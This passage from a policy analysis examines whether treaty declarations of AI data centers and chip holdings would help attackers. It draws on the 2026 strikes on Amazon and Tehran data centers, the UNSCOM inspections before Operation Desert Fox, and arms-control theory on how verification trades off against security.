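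An honest state gets some of the same protection if its rival can't rule out a hidden reserve. With a 20 percent error in the total, the rival would have to allow for up to 300,000 hidden chips even if there were none. Good verification would remove that doubt by showing that the register is complete. The rival would then know that a strike on the listed sites would leave no reserve. Fetter raised the same worry about national totals, and it would be most serious for a state that had declared everything and kept most of its chips on a few large campuses.

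## What past strikes show about the information attackers used

In 2026 Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, and American or Israeli forces apparently attacked data centers in Tehran. No agreement had required anyone to declare these sites, so the strikes give some idea of what an attacker can find out without a declaration. The strikes began on March 1, just after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a drone strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. According to UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), this was the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

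### Confirmed damage and unconfirmed claims

Amazon confirmed that drones "directly struck" its two UAE sites in March and that another landed near its Bahrain site, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*. It is less clear that Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. TradingPedia's *Iran-Linked Media Flags Big Tech Sites as Regional Targets* (2026) blames debris from a strike on something else, and NDTV also treats Iran's intention as uncertain. Yet Bahrain is the site that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) later said it had chosen on purpose, though it may have been taking credit for an accident.

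Iran's claims about its April strikes are only partly supported. NDTV, citing the Financial Times, reported that another drone struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain on April 1. The IRGC said it had "destroyed" the facility, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, but the company later acknowledged losing more of its Bahrain infrastructure that month. Iran also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2. Dubai's government media office denied it, according to a headline in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily.

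In July, after fighting resumed, the IRGC said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. There was no independent evidence for the claim when TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) appeared on July 22. Two days later, the IRGC said it had hit an Amazon data center again and destroyed the remaining buildings, but it did not say where the center was.

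Bloomberg then compared pictures released by Iran with images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. According to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, the Sentinel-2 images showed damage at two sites, in the places where Iran said it would be, but were too coarse to show how much. Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon* adds that ACLED, an organization that monitors conflicts, dates the strikes to between July 18 and 24. Iran therefore hit the sites in July, but no independent source has confirmed that it destroyed them.

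The effects lasted much longer than the attacks. Amazon divides each of its data center regions into at least three "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centers. The Bahrain region went completely offline in April when it lost a second zone. On September 15 Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It was still trying to restore the other two UAE zones, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere. It is unclear how much of the final loss in Bahrain dates from July.

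### How Iran could have found the buildings

Amazon does not usually disclose how many data centers it has, but it publishes a list of its regions. AP reports that three of the 39 are in the Middle East, in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel. Amazon also says that the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometers of each other. Bahrain has about the same land area as New York City, so anyone who knows that Amazon has a region there has a fairly small area to search.

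Data centers are also costly to conceal, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out. But no public evidence shows how Iran got the addresses. It could have used press reports and satellite images, or its agents could have asked someone who had worked on the buildings.

The list of Amazon data center addresses that WikiLeaks published in 2018 is very unlikely to have included the buildings that Iran hit. The list, an internal Amazon document with the addresses of more than 100 data centers, dated from late 2015, and Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022. The leak does show that a company's confidential list of addresses can become public, and much of that list is probably still accurate because buildings don't move.

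On March 10, after the first strikes, Tasnim, a news agency linked to the IRGC, named about 30 sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir as Iran's new targets in the region. According to TradingPedia, they included the two Amazon data centers that Iran had already hit in the UAE, as well as ordinary offices and an Nvidia engineering center in Israel. Companies generally publish their office addresses, so Iran didn't need spying to compile much of the list. A White House spokeswoman told CBS News that the government was aware of all potential Iranian targets (*Iran says major U.S. tech firms are targets in the Middle East*).

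Iran's March strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. This is only weak evidence that Iran knew anything about how Amazon had organized its sites, because it could easily have happened by chance. If each zone has the same number of buildings, two buildings picked at random will be in different zones at least two times in three.

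The July strikes suggest that Iran did not care whether a site was running. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline for months by then, and the company's public status page listed it as unavailable. Either nobody in Tehran checked the page, or Iran wanted to hit the buildings anyway. The second explanation seems more likely, because the IRGC presented the strike as retaliation for an American attack on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which is still under construction. A declaration that the servers were switched off would presumably have made no difference.

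Iran also had high-resolution satellite images from an unidentified source. Tasnim published some showing the July damage while Planet Labs and Vantor were still restricting their coverage of the region. These images were taken after the strikes, so they don't prove that Iran had equally good ones beforehand. They suggest that the restrictions affected journalists more than they affected Iran, since Bloomberg had to rely on lower-resolution Sentinel-2 images.

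All of this evidence comes from sites that Iran found. Amazon doesn't publish a count of its buildings, so outsiders can't tell whether Iran knew about all of them or only a few. An attacker trying to eliminate a country's computing capacity would need a complete list, but Iran seriously damaged Amazon's business in two countries by hitting a handful of buildings. Iran might therefore have learned of more Amazon buildings from a full register without changing its attacks much.

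### Owners and customers instead of chips

The attackers' reasons, where they gave any, were mostly about who owned a site and whom it served.

| Site or group of sites | Attacker | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Bahrain site, March | Iran | To identify how the centers support enemy military and intelligence work |
| About 30 sites on the March list | Iran (threat) | Work on AI, coordination of cloud services, alleged supply of military bodies |
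| 18 American companies, March 31 | Iran (threat) | Alleged supply of targeting data for assassinations of Iranians |
| Amazon's Bahrain sites, July | Iran | Retaliation for a strike on a nuclear plant; alleged support for US forces |
| Bank Sepah's data center, Tehran | Apparently the US or Israel | No official reason reported; the bank pays military salaries |
| Sharif University's data center, Tehran | Reportedly the US and Israel | No official reason reported; the center supports AI work |

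None of the reasons concerns the type or number of chips in a building. The clearest threat against a large AI site came in April, when Iran said it would annihilate the planned one-gigawatt Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. TechSpot describes the campus as a $30 billion project backed by OpenAI, Nvidia and others. Its backers had already announced it publicly. There is no report that Iran has attacked it, but the UAE is now considering dispersing a major AI project or putting parts of it underground, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

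*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to Iran's Fars News Agency, the purpose of the March strike in Bahrain was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy. Taken literally, this means that Iran attacked the site without knowing what the site was used for. The wording may be a clumsy translation, but outsiders could not have known much about the site's role. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work, but UNIDIR found no public information on whether the data centers Iran hit were contributing to military operations. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that classified government work stays in facilities used only by the United States, though the strikes may have affected some contractors' data.

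*Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) explains that a site's function is hard to establish from outside because cloud providers move work between buildings according to demand and don't reveal what runs where. It also points out that the law of armed conflict requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a military target before striking it, so a state can't lawfully bomb a building to find out what it is for. A declaration wouldn't show what a site is for unless it covered the site's customers, and even then it might be out of date as soon as the provider moved their work.

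The register in the MIRI draft would not name owners or customers, so Iran would have learned little from it about the military connections that supposedly justified attacking Amazon. This gives the case for declarations some support, but Iran's stated reason may not have been its real one. Iran had an incentive to say it was attacking a military supporter, because a purely commercial target would have been harder to justify.

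Google shares Amazon's best-known link to Israel, a $1.2 billion government contract called Project Nimbus that the two companies won together in 2021. Google was also on Tasnim's list, yet the confirmed strikes in the Gulf all hit sites that Amazon used. UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war* cites a Bloomberg report's explanation that Google and Microsoft are less obvious targets because they more often lease space from local operators. If that is right, uncertainty about which buildings Google used protected it, and a list of tenants would have removed that protection.

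Leasing space in another company's building did not protect Amazon in July. According to Clubic, one of the two damaged sites in Bahrain belonged to the local telecommunications company Batelco, which hosted some of Amazon's equipment. Iran evidently either knew who the tenant was or wanted to hit the building for another reason. Amazon had been operating in Bahrain since 2019, and many customers, contractors and Batelco employees could have known about the arrangement. This case suggests that operators can't rely on a tenant's name staying secret.

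### The strikes in Tehran

The United States and Israel know far more about Iran than Iran can learn about the Gulf from public sources, and the reported strikes in Tehran seem to have been more selective. On March 11 a missile hit a data center of Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays the salaries of much of Iran's military, including the IRGC. The Jerusalem Post expected the strike to interrupt those payments temporarily. The missile apparently came from American or Israeli forces, according to NDTV.

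Iran International, a London-based outlet opposed to the Iranian government, reported that the bank was processing military salaries when the missile hit. If so, the attackers may have known what the site was doing that day, which satellite images seldom show. The timing could also be a coincidence, since paying that many people may take days. A declaration of AI chips would not have helped anyone choose this target, because the bank mattered for its role in paying the military.

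Of the past strikes, the one on Sharif University's data center comes closest to an attack on AI computing. Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit* describes the center as infrastructure for Iran's AI work and attributes the strike to the United States and Israel. The university's president, speaking from the damaged site, called Sharif a scientific institution dedicated to spreading knowledge. It is not public how much computing capacity the attackers thought they were destroying, or whether AI was the reason for the strike. The site belonged to one of Iran's best-known universities, so its address would have been easy to find.

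These cases are some evidence that attackers can find and hit data centers without a formal list. They are much weaker evidence about what a declaration would add to a campaign against large AI campuses, because all the confirmed Gulf targets were ordinary cloud facilities and the planning files of Iran, Israel and the United States are not public. An AI campus is generally easier to find than an ordinary cloud building, which suggests that attackers would need a list even less to locate one. But the 2026 strikes don't show how well attackers can judge the number of chips on a campus.

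### The inspectors' folders in Iraq

Iraq had let inspectors in before it was bombed in 1998, and the attackers appear to have used what the inspectors learned. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. More than 7,000 inspectors served on it over seven years. In December 1998 its chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq had not given the full cooperation it had promised. The United States and Britain had already ordered an attack on December 13, expecting a negative report, according to the Arms Control Association. UNSCOM's staff left the country, and the bombing, Operation Desert Fox, began on December 16 and lasted four days.

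A month later William Arkin, a defense analyst, obtained the target list and discussed the planning with almost a dozen knowledgeable officers and analysts. In his Washington Post article *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999), he reported that UNSCOM had compiled a folder on each building it wanted to inspect, and that the folders pilots and missile crews used to attack were based on these.

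The official purpose was to "degrade" Iraq's weapons programs and "diminish" its threat to its neighbors. Arkin counted 100 targets, of which only 13 were facilities for chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Another 35 were part of Iraq's air defenses, and three were army bases that might have supported an invasion of Kuwait. The remaining 49 belonged to the regime, including palaces, secret police offices and the barracks of the guards who protected Saddam Hussein.

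The inspectors knew about these guards because the same units were hiding the weapons. In 1991 American aircraft had hit only two installations associated with protecting Saddam. In 1998 such sites made up a fifth of the target list, and American planners had not known about some of the places bombed in 1991. At one large palace complex, which they had also bombed in 1991, the Americans could now attack the buildings that housed particular units. In the terms used for AI sites, the inspectors had revealed some new locations and also what went on inside places already visible to satellites.

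They also made the attackers more confident. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, insisted on bombing only sites that planners had identified with a high degree of certainty. UNSCOM's cameras were watching all the suspected missile facilities, so these met Zinni's standard. Most suspected chemical and biological production sites did not, and Arkin says this is why the attackers spared them. The defense secretary, William Cohen, gave a different reason. He said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Strikes Focus on Clear and Present Danger*, that factories with both civilian and military uses were strictly off limits because legitimate businesses might be only a floor away. If Arkin is right, good inspection data influenced which buildings the attackers hit as well as how precisely they hit them.

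Arkin's account is plausible, but the most important part of it rests on unnamed sources. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, made similar accusations, but he was a harsh critic of the government and had resigned in protest at what he saw as a lack of American support. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner 1999) reported these accusations as a source of suspicion, not as settled fact. On December 17, a month before Arkin's article appeared, Butler responded to a different charge, that he had written his report to suit Washington. His reply, quoted by the Acronym Institute, was that the report "danced to no one's tune", which doesn't address what the Pentagon did with UNSCOM's folders.

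It is also unclear how much of the information was UNSCOM's own. In March 1998 the commission adopted an American eavesdropping system so secret that only a few Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to what it produced. The United States therefore used UNSCOM to get its own equipment into Iraq, and might have learned some of the same things by other means. Nobody outside the two governments can compare the actual target list with the one they would have made without inspectors.

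The damaging information came from inspections and spying rather than from Iraq's own declarations, which is the most important detail for AI agreements. Inspectors went looking for secret police offices that Iraq had not listed because they suspected it of cheating. Inspectors searching for undeclared chips would likewise have to visit buildings that were not on the register, and some of these would probably belong to the armed forces or the intelligence services. A state might therefore give away more through these searches than through its declaration.

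The draft AI treaties differ in how easily an attacker could repeat what Arkin describes. UNSCOM was supposed to work for the United Nations as a whole, so using its folders for a bombing campaign would have been a misuse. MIRI's draft would entitle the United States and China each to the equivalent of those folders. The treaty text in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would keep more of that information inside an international agency, but UNSCOM was an international body too, and it depended on American intelligence.

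The attackers lost their access because Iraq did not let the inspectors return after the bombing. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) concluded that Desert Fox had ended UNSCOM. By then the commission had dismantled most of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons capabilities and its ballistic missiles. The United States had used its best source of information about Iraq's weapons programs for a four-day campaign, and afterward it had to judge from outside whether Iraq was rebuilding them.

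## Whether the added information would change a decision to strike

Iran hit Amazon's data centers in 2026 without a declaration to guide it. A declaration would increase the harm only if it led to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, or made an attack more destructive. Theories of preventive war, which try to explain when a state would rather fight now than face a stronger rival later, suggest a simple way to judge when a declaration would have either effect.

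### A rule for deciding to strike

A state that weighs costs and benefits will attack if:

*Chance of success × benefit > cost*

A state attacks if its chance of success is greater than the cost of attacking divided by the benefit. The cost includes retaliation, lost trade and the anger of other countries.

Suppose a major power's own intelligence gives it an 80 percent chance of crippling a rival's AI program, and a declaration would raise this to 85 percent. The declaration changes the decision to strike only if the major power's expected losses from a strike are between 80 and 85 percent of what it would gain from success. At 70 percent it would attack even without the declaration, and at 90 percent it would hold back even with it. If every percentage from 0 to 100 were equally likely, the declaration would change the decision one time in twenty. Between two nuclear powers, the losses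 may well exceed the gain, and then even certain success would not justify a strike.

A reader who starts at 0.30 may gain much more, depending on why it starts there. The figures in this table are invented.

| Reader | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Cost-to-benefit ratios at which the declaration causes a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major power with good satellites | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
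| Smaller state with good missiles but poor intelligence | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| Armed group with few weapons | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 to 0.32 |

Declarations are worrying in the case of the smaller state because information was what it lacked. The armed group also started with little information, but it lacked weapons too, and a list of addresses doesn't supply them.

The rule treats the cost and benefit of an attack as fixed, but a declaration could change those too. Raising the probability from 0.80 to 0.85 increases the expected benefit by about 6 percent. A 6 percent fall in the cost would make an attack more attractive by about the same amount, and a 6 percent fall in the benefit would cancel the effect of the better information. For a major power, a declaration's effect on its fears or its excuses for attacking could easily matter more than the new facts.

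### Why proof of compliance can help an attacker

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer to limit them, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because the inspections needed to rule out cheating may also show a rival things that would help it in a conflict. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can always dispel this fear by letting its rival look wherever it likes.

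In their model, two states bargain repeatedly. One may secretly arm, and the other may offer a settlement or take a costly action, such as a limited strike, an invasion or an arms buildup of its own. The first state also chooses whether to allow monitoring, which makes cheating easier to detect but may improve the other state's prospects in a conflict.

A deal must therefore meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information than keep the deal (the security requirement). If the least monitoring that deters cheating is more than the most that is safe, no deal is possible. The security requirement is:

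*1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)*

The right-hand side is the value of lasting peace, with each period worth 1 and discounted by a factor δ relative to the one before. The left-hand side adds up what the two states could get by breaking the deal. *W* is what the monitoring state expects from a conflict while its rival is open to monitoring. The rival can shut the monitors out and arm, at a cost *k* and with a chance λ of success. It expects *N* from a conflict once it has armed, and *V* from a world without a deal if arming fails. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of the benefits can satisfy both states.

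The information a declaration adds affects this formula through *W*. If an attacker would learn nothing useful from monitoring, *W* does not change, and Coe and Vaynman prove that some level of imperfect monitoring will then always support a deal. Comparing a declaration with open sources therefore means estimating how much the declaration would raise *W*.

But *W* covers more than bombing. A rival that learned how many chips a state had might buy more of its own. In the 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would show how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government worried that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. A state might object to a declaration for the same reason if it had fewer AI chips than its allies believed.

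Negotiators have sometimes dealt with this problem by limiting what inspectors can see. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles made there. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered targeting information. Coe and Vaynman think a deal with perfect transparency might have been too unsafe for Iran to accept. By that logic, the military clusters on the MIRI draft's proposed register would be among the hardest items to negotiate.

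Their evidence is strongest for Britain and the United States, whose archives are open. They acknowledge that internal Soviet discussions are harder to find.

### Whether AI is too entangled to inspect

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 kinds of military technology by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology (integration). Inspectors have to look closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see a lot besides what they came for when the technology is widely used in both sectors.

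Technologies with both problems fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control. They found five cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. The only agreement covering any of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has major verification problems. Nuclear technology is outside the dead zone because inspectors who visit a civilian enrichment plant learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, even though the plant can also make material for bombs.

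Vaynman and Volpe's prediction that AI will fall into the dead zone, with insurmountable obstacles to controlling it, is too strong for an agreement about chips. They are thinking of algorithms, and their data set excludes components such as microprocessors. The MIRI draft would avoid part of the distinguishability problem by limiting large training runs whether a company or an army carried them out. Inspectors would need to know how big a run was, but not whether it was military.

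Integration remains a serious problem because one campus may serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies as well as researchers. A list of a country's AI sites would therefore also show some of what its economy depends on. Daley reasonably places computing clusters between missile silos, which are large and easy to recognize, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons.

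The two studies also disagree about why the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in the early 1970s after failing in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched its missiles and space rockets from similar-looking pads, but by the end of the decade the missiles were going into underground silos, which made them easy to tell apart from space rockets.

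The second explanation is less encouraging for AI. Satellites can already locate the big computing campuses, but sharper images will not help much if a forbidden training run and an ordinary commercial one look the same from above. States would then have to declare what their chips are doing, which is more sensitive information than their location.

### What satellites have already given away

The objection to declarations closely matches one in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021), that an agreement revealing where military bases are gives the adversary "a list of targets" for a future war. No procedure can prevent this, because the information that proves compliance also helps the attacker.

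Her article also contains the best reply, which is that naming a base for inspection creates no new weakness if satellite images already show where it is. That reply works for a gigawatt AI campus but not for a computing cluster in the basement of a ministry.

A declaration could still help a rival by saving it work. Vaynman explains that when satellites were few and expensive, information an adversary volunteered freed them for other targets. She thinks this matters much less now that images are plentiful. It may still matter when searching for small AI sites, which takes analysts' time as well as images.

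For information that is still secret, Vaynman recommends what she calls demonstrable control, meaning that both sides can check exactly what a monitoring tool collects. A fixed camera offers a lot of control because the parties can agree on its resolution and where it points. A human inspector offers less because the host can choose the inspector's route and confiscate the notes, but cannot stop the inspector from looking around or know what the inspector remembers.

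### Harmless data in combination

Controlling each piece of information separately may not be enough, because a rival can combine it with others. Suppose a state declares that a building holds 57,000 chips, which would draw about 100 megawatts at full load, as in the earlier example. If the utility's records show a draw of only 60 megawatts, a rival can infer that much of the building's capacity is idle, which neither figure would reveal alone.

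Daley's examples concern more intrusive agreements, under which states would declare large training runs in advance. Regular statements that a laboratory had stayed within the limits might reveal how often it ran experiments. Records of which chips were available, and when they failed, might show how reliable a country's computing was. Vaynman makes the related point that a state used to have a fair idea of what it needed to hide, but if a rival's intelligence analysts can use AI to find patterns across many sources, the state can no longer tell which details are safe to release.

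Daley thinks this could set off a vicious cycle. A state that fears such inferences will release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the first state more afraid of spying. Better analysis can speed up the cycle because it helps detect cheating but also extracts more secrets from the same data.

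His remedy is "filterability", meaning that monitoring systems should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to audit what they collect and keep. He cites research that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but admits that nobody knows whether the idea would work against a hostile government. Filterability also could not stop intelligence agencies from combining the answer with their own information.

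Daley gives no measured example of a harmful inference from AI compliance data, so the size of the problem is unknown. From most of his examples, a rival would learn about the pace of research, not how to destroy a building. That could still affect the timing of a strike, because a government that had decided to attack before its rival reached some milestone would want to know how close the rival was.

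### Confirmation, justification and leaks

A declaration might also matter more than its new facts suggest, partly because it can confirm an attacker's guesses. Suppose an attacker's plan requires hitting ten sites, and the attacker is 90 percent sure that it has identified each one correctly. If its errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. If the attacker believed a declaration that confirmed all ten, that chance would rise to nearly 100 percent, even though the declaration added no new addresses.

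For famous campuses, though, 90 percent is much too low an estimate of the chance that each identification is right. At 99 percent per site, the chance that all ten are right is about 90 percent. Few plans would need a perfect list. In the earlier example of a state with most of its computing capacity at six campuses, an attacker could miss one and still destroy more than half the total. Confirmation is therefore most useful when it concerns second-tier sites or when the attacker must destroy every site.

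A declaration might also help a government justify an attack. Vaynman notes that accusations based on secret intelligence tend to sound like "just trust us", because the government cannot reveal its sources. She expects commercial satellite images to make violations easier to prove to allies and to voters at home. A declaration could be even better evidence, since the accused state would have written it. If it made an attack look more legitimate, it would lower the cost of attacking. By the earlier arithmetic, a 6 percent reduction in that cost would matter as much to a major power as the improved chance of success.

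Possessing declared chips would not be an offense. If a state had kept to the limits, its declaration would help to prove this and make a strike harder to justify. If it had broken them, an attacker would justify the strike mainly by citing evidence of the breach and the clause in the MIRI draft that permits "protective actions". Iran gave reasons for attacking Amazon without any official record of what the buildings held. A declaration would be more dangerous if it said that a site does military work, because the state could then find it hard to deny that the site is a military target.

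The third worry is that the registers could leak. The MIRI draft would give full copies to the technical body, the United States and China. If each had a 1 percent chance of a leak in any year, the chance of at least one leak in ten years would be about 26 percent. The 1 percent is only a guess, but the risk grows with the number of holders and the years they keep the data.

A leak of the declarations would again matter most if it reached a state with capable missiles and poor intelligence. An armed group with a few drones probably wants a famous target, and the locations of the famous campuses are already public. A major power would have little use for a stolen copy. Releasing the details in stages, as Fetter proposed for nuclear warheads, would limit how much a single leak could reveal.

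### When a declaration reassures

A credible declaration might also make an attack less attractive by reducing the fear behind it. Vaynman and Volpe describe a similar case from 1967, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was being negotiated. West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also recognized that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, and so give the Soviets less reason to attack.

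Under the decision rule, reassurance outweighs better targeting for a major power at 0.80 if it lowers the perceived benefit of an attack by only about 6 percent. For the smaller state that goes from 0.30 to 0.60, reassurance would have to halve the perceived benefit, so it is a much weaker protection against that state.

The German case is encouraging, but inspectors there reassured Moscow by finding no weapons program, whereas a declaration of AI sites would show that a large AI program existed. The declaration would reassure a rival only if the state had also accepted limits that inspectors could check. In the early stage of the MIRI plan, states would disclose their data centers before any limits applied.

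The contents of a declaration could also alarm a rival. A government that expects a declaration of 1.8 million chips may be reassured by a figure of 1.2 million or alarmed by one of 2.4 million. If its estimate was unbiased, it can't expect the declaration to be good news on average. A government that plans for the worst case, however, will usually find the true figure less alarming than the one it had planned for.

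Daley adds that the effect depends on how much a lead in AI is worth. Both sides gain from early warning if neither expects a small lead to last, but the leader has little reason to give warning if a lead might bring a permanent monopoly. In that case, a declaration could make the other side more tempted to strike by revealing how far behind it was.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that exposed data centers might even help keep the peace. They argue that if one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, perhaps by covertly degrading training runs, launching cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bombing data centers. Because every major power can expect this, each should be deterred from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine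 of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states keep deterrence stable by making clear in advance how they would escalate, building data centers far from cities, and allowing "transparency into datacenters". A declaration could help provide that transparency. If rivals know where a state's sites are, the state is less likely to finish a forbidden project before they can stop it, so it has less reason to start one.

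An attacker would gain little by striking a rival that is doing ordinary work, so a slightly better chance of success would make no difference. If the rival is about to build a superintelligence, the benefit of a strike is enormous, and the attacker would probably strike anyway.

The nuclear comparison has a weakness, however. Mutual assured destruction discourages a first strike because the victim can still retaliate. A successful attack on an AI project removes what the attacker feared, which gives a frightened state a reason to strike early. Better information about a rival's sites would strengthen both deterrence and the temptation to attack.

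*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that large projects with government backing might become very resistant to cyberattack, and that AI-assisted surveillance might make covert sabotage infeasible. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Physical attack, which Hendrycks and his co-authors present as a last resort, could become the only option. A register of addresses would help an attacker far more with missiles than with hacking, so declarations could make the most dangerous form of deterrence easier to carry out.

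MAIM also requires states to recognize a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list surveillance of rival AI projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that anyone could tell military AI from civilian AI without access to the systems' inner workings. Daley does not discuss MAIM, but several of his warnings apply to it. More efficient algorithms could produce a dangerous model from a run that looked too small to matter, and a model can gain new abilities from extra computation while in use, with no new training run to detect. If a rival discovers a run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, destroying the data center comes too late.

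False alarms could be just as serious. Suppose one large training run in 50 is a real bid for dominance, and a rival's intelligence agencies flag 90 percent of such bids and 10 percent of the harmless runs. Only about 16 percent of the flagged runs would then be dangerous, so a government that struck at every alarm would usually be bombing ordinary commercial work. Advance reports of training runs might improve these odds if inspectors could check them, but a list of sites would not. If the reports cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 10 percent to 1 percent, about 65 percent of the flagged runs would be dangerous.
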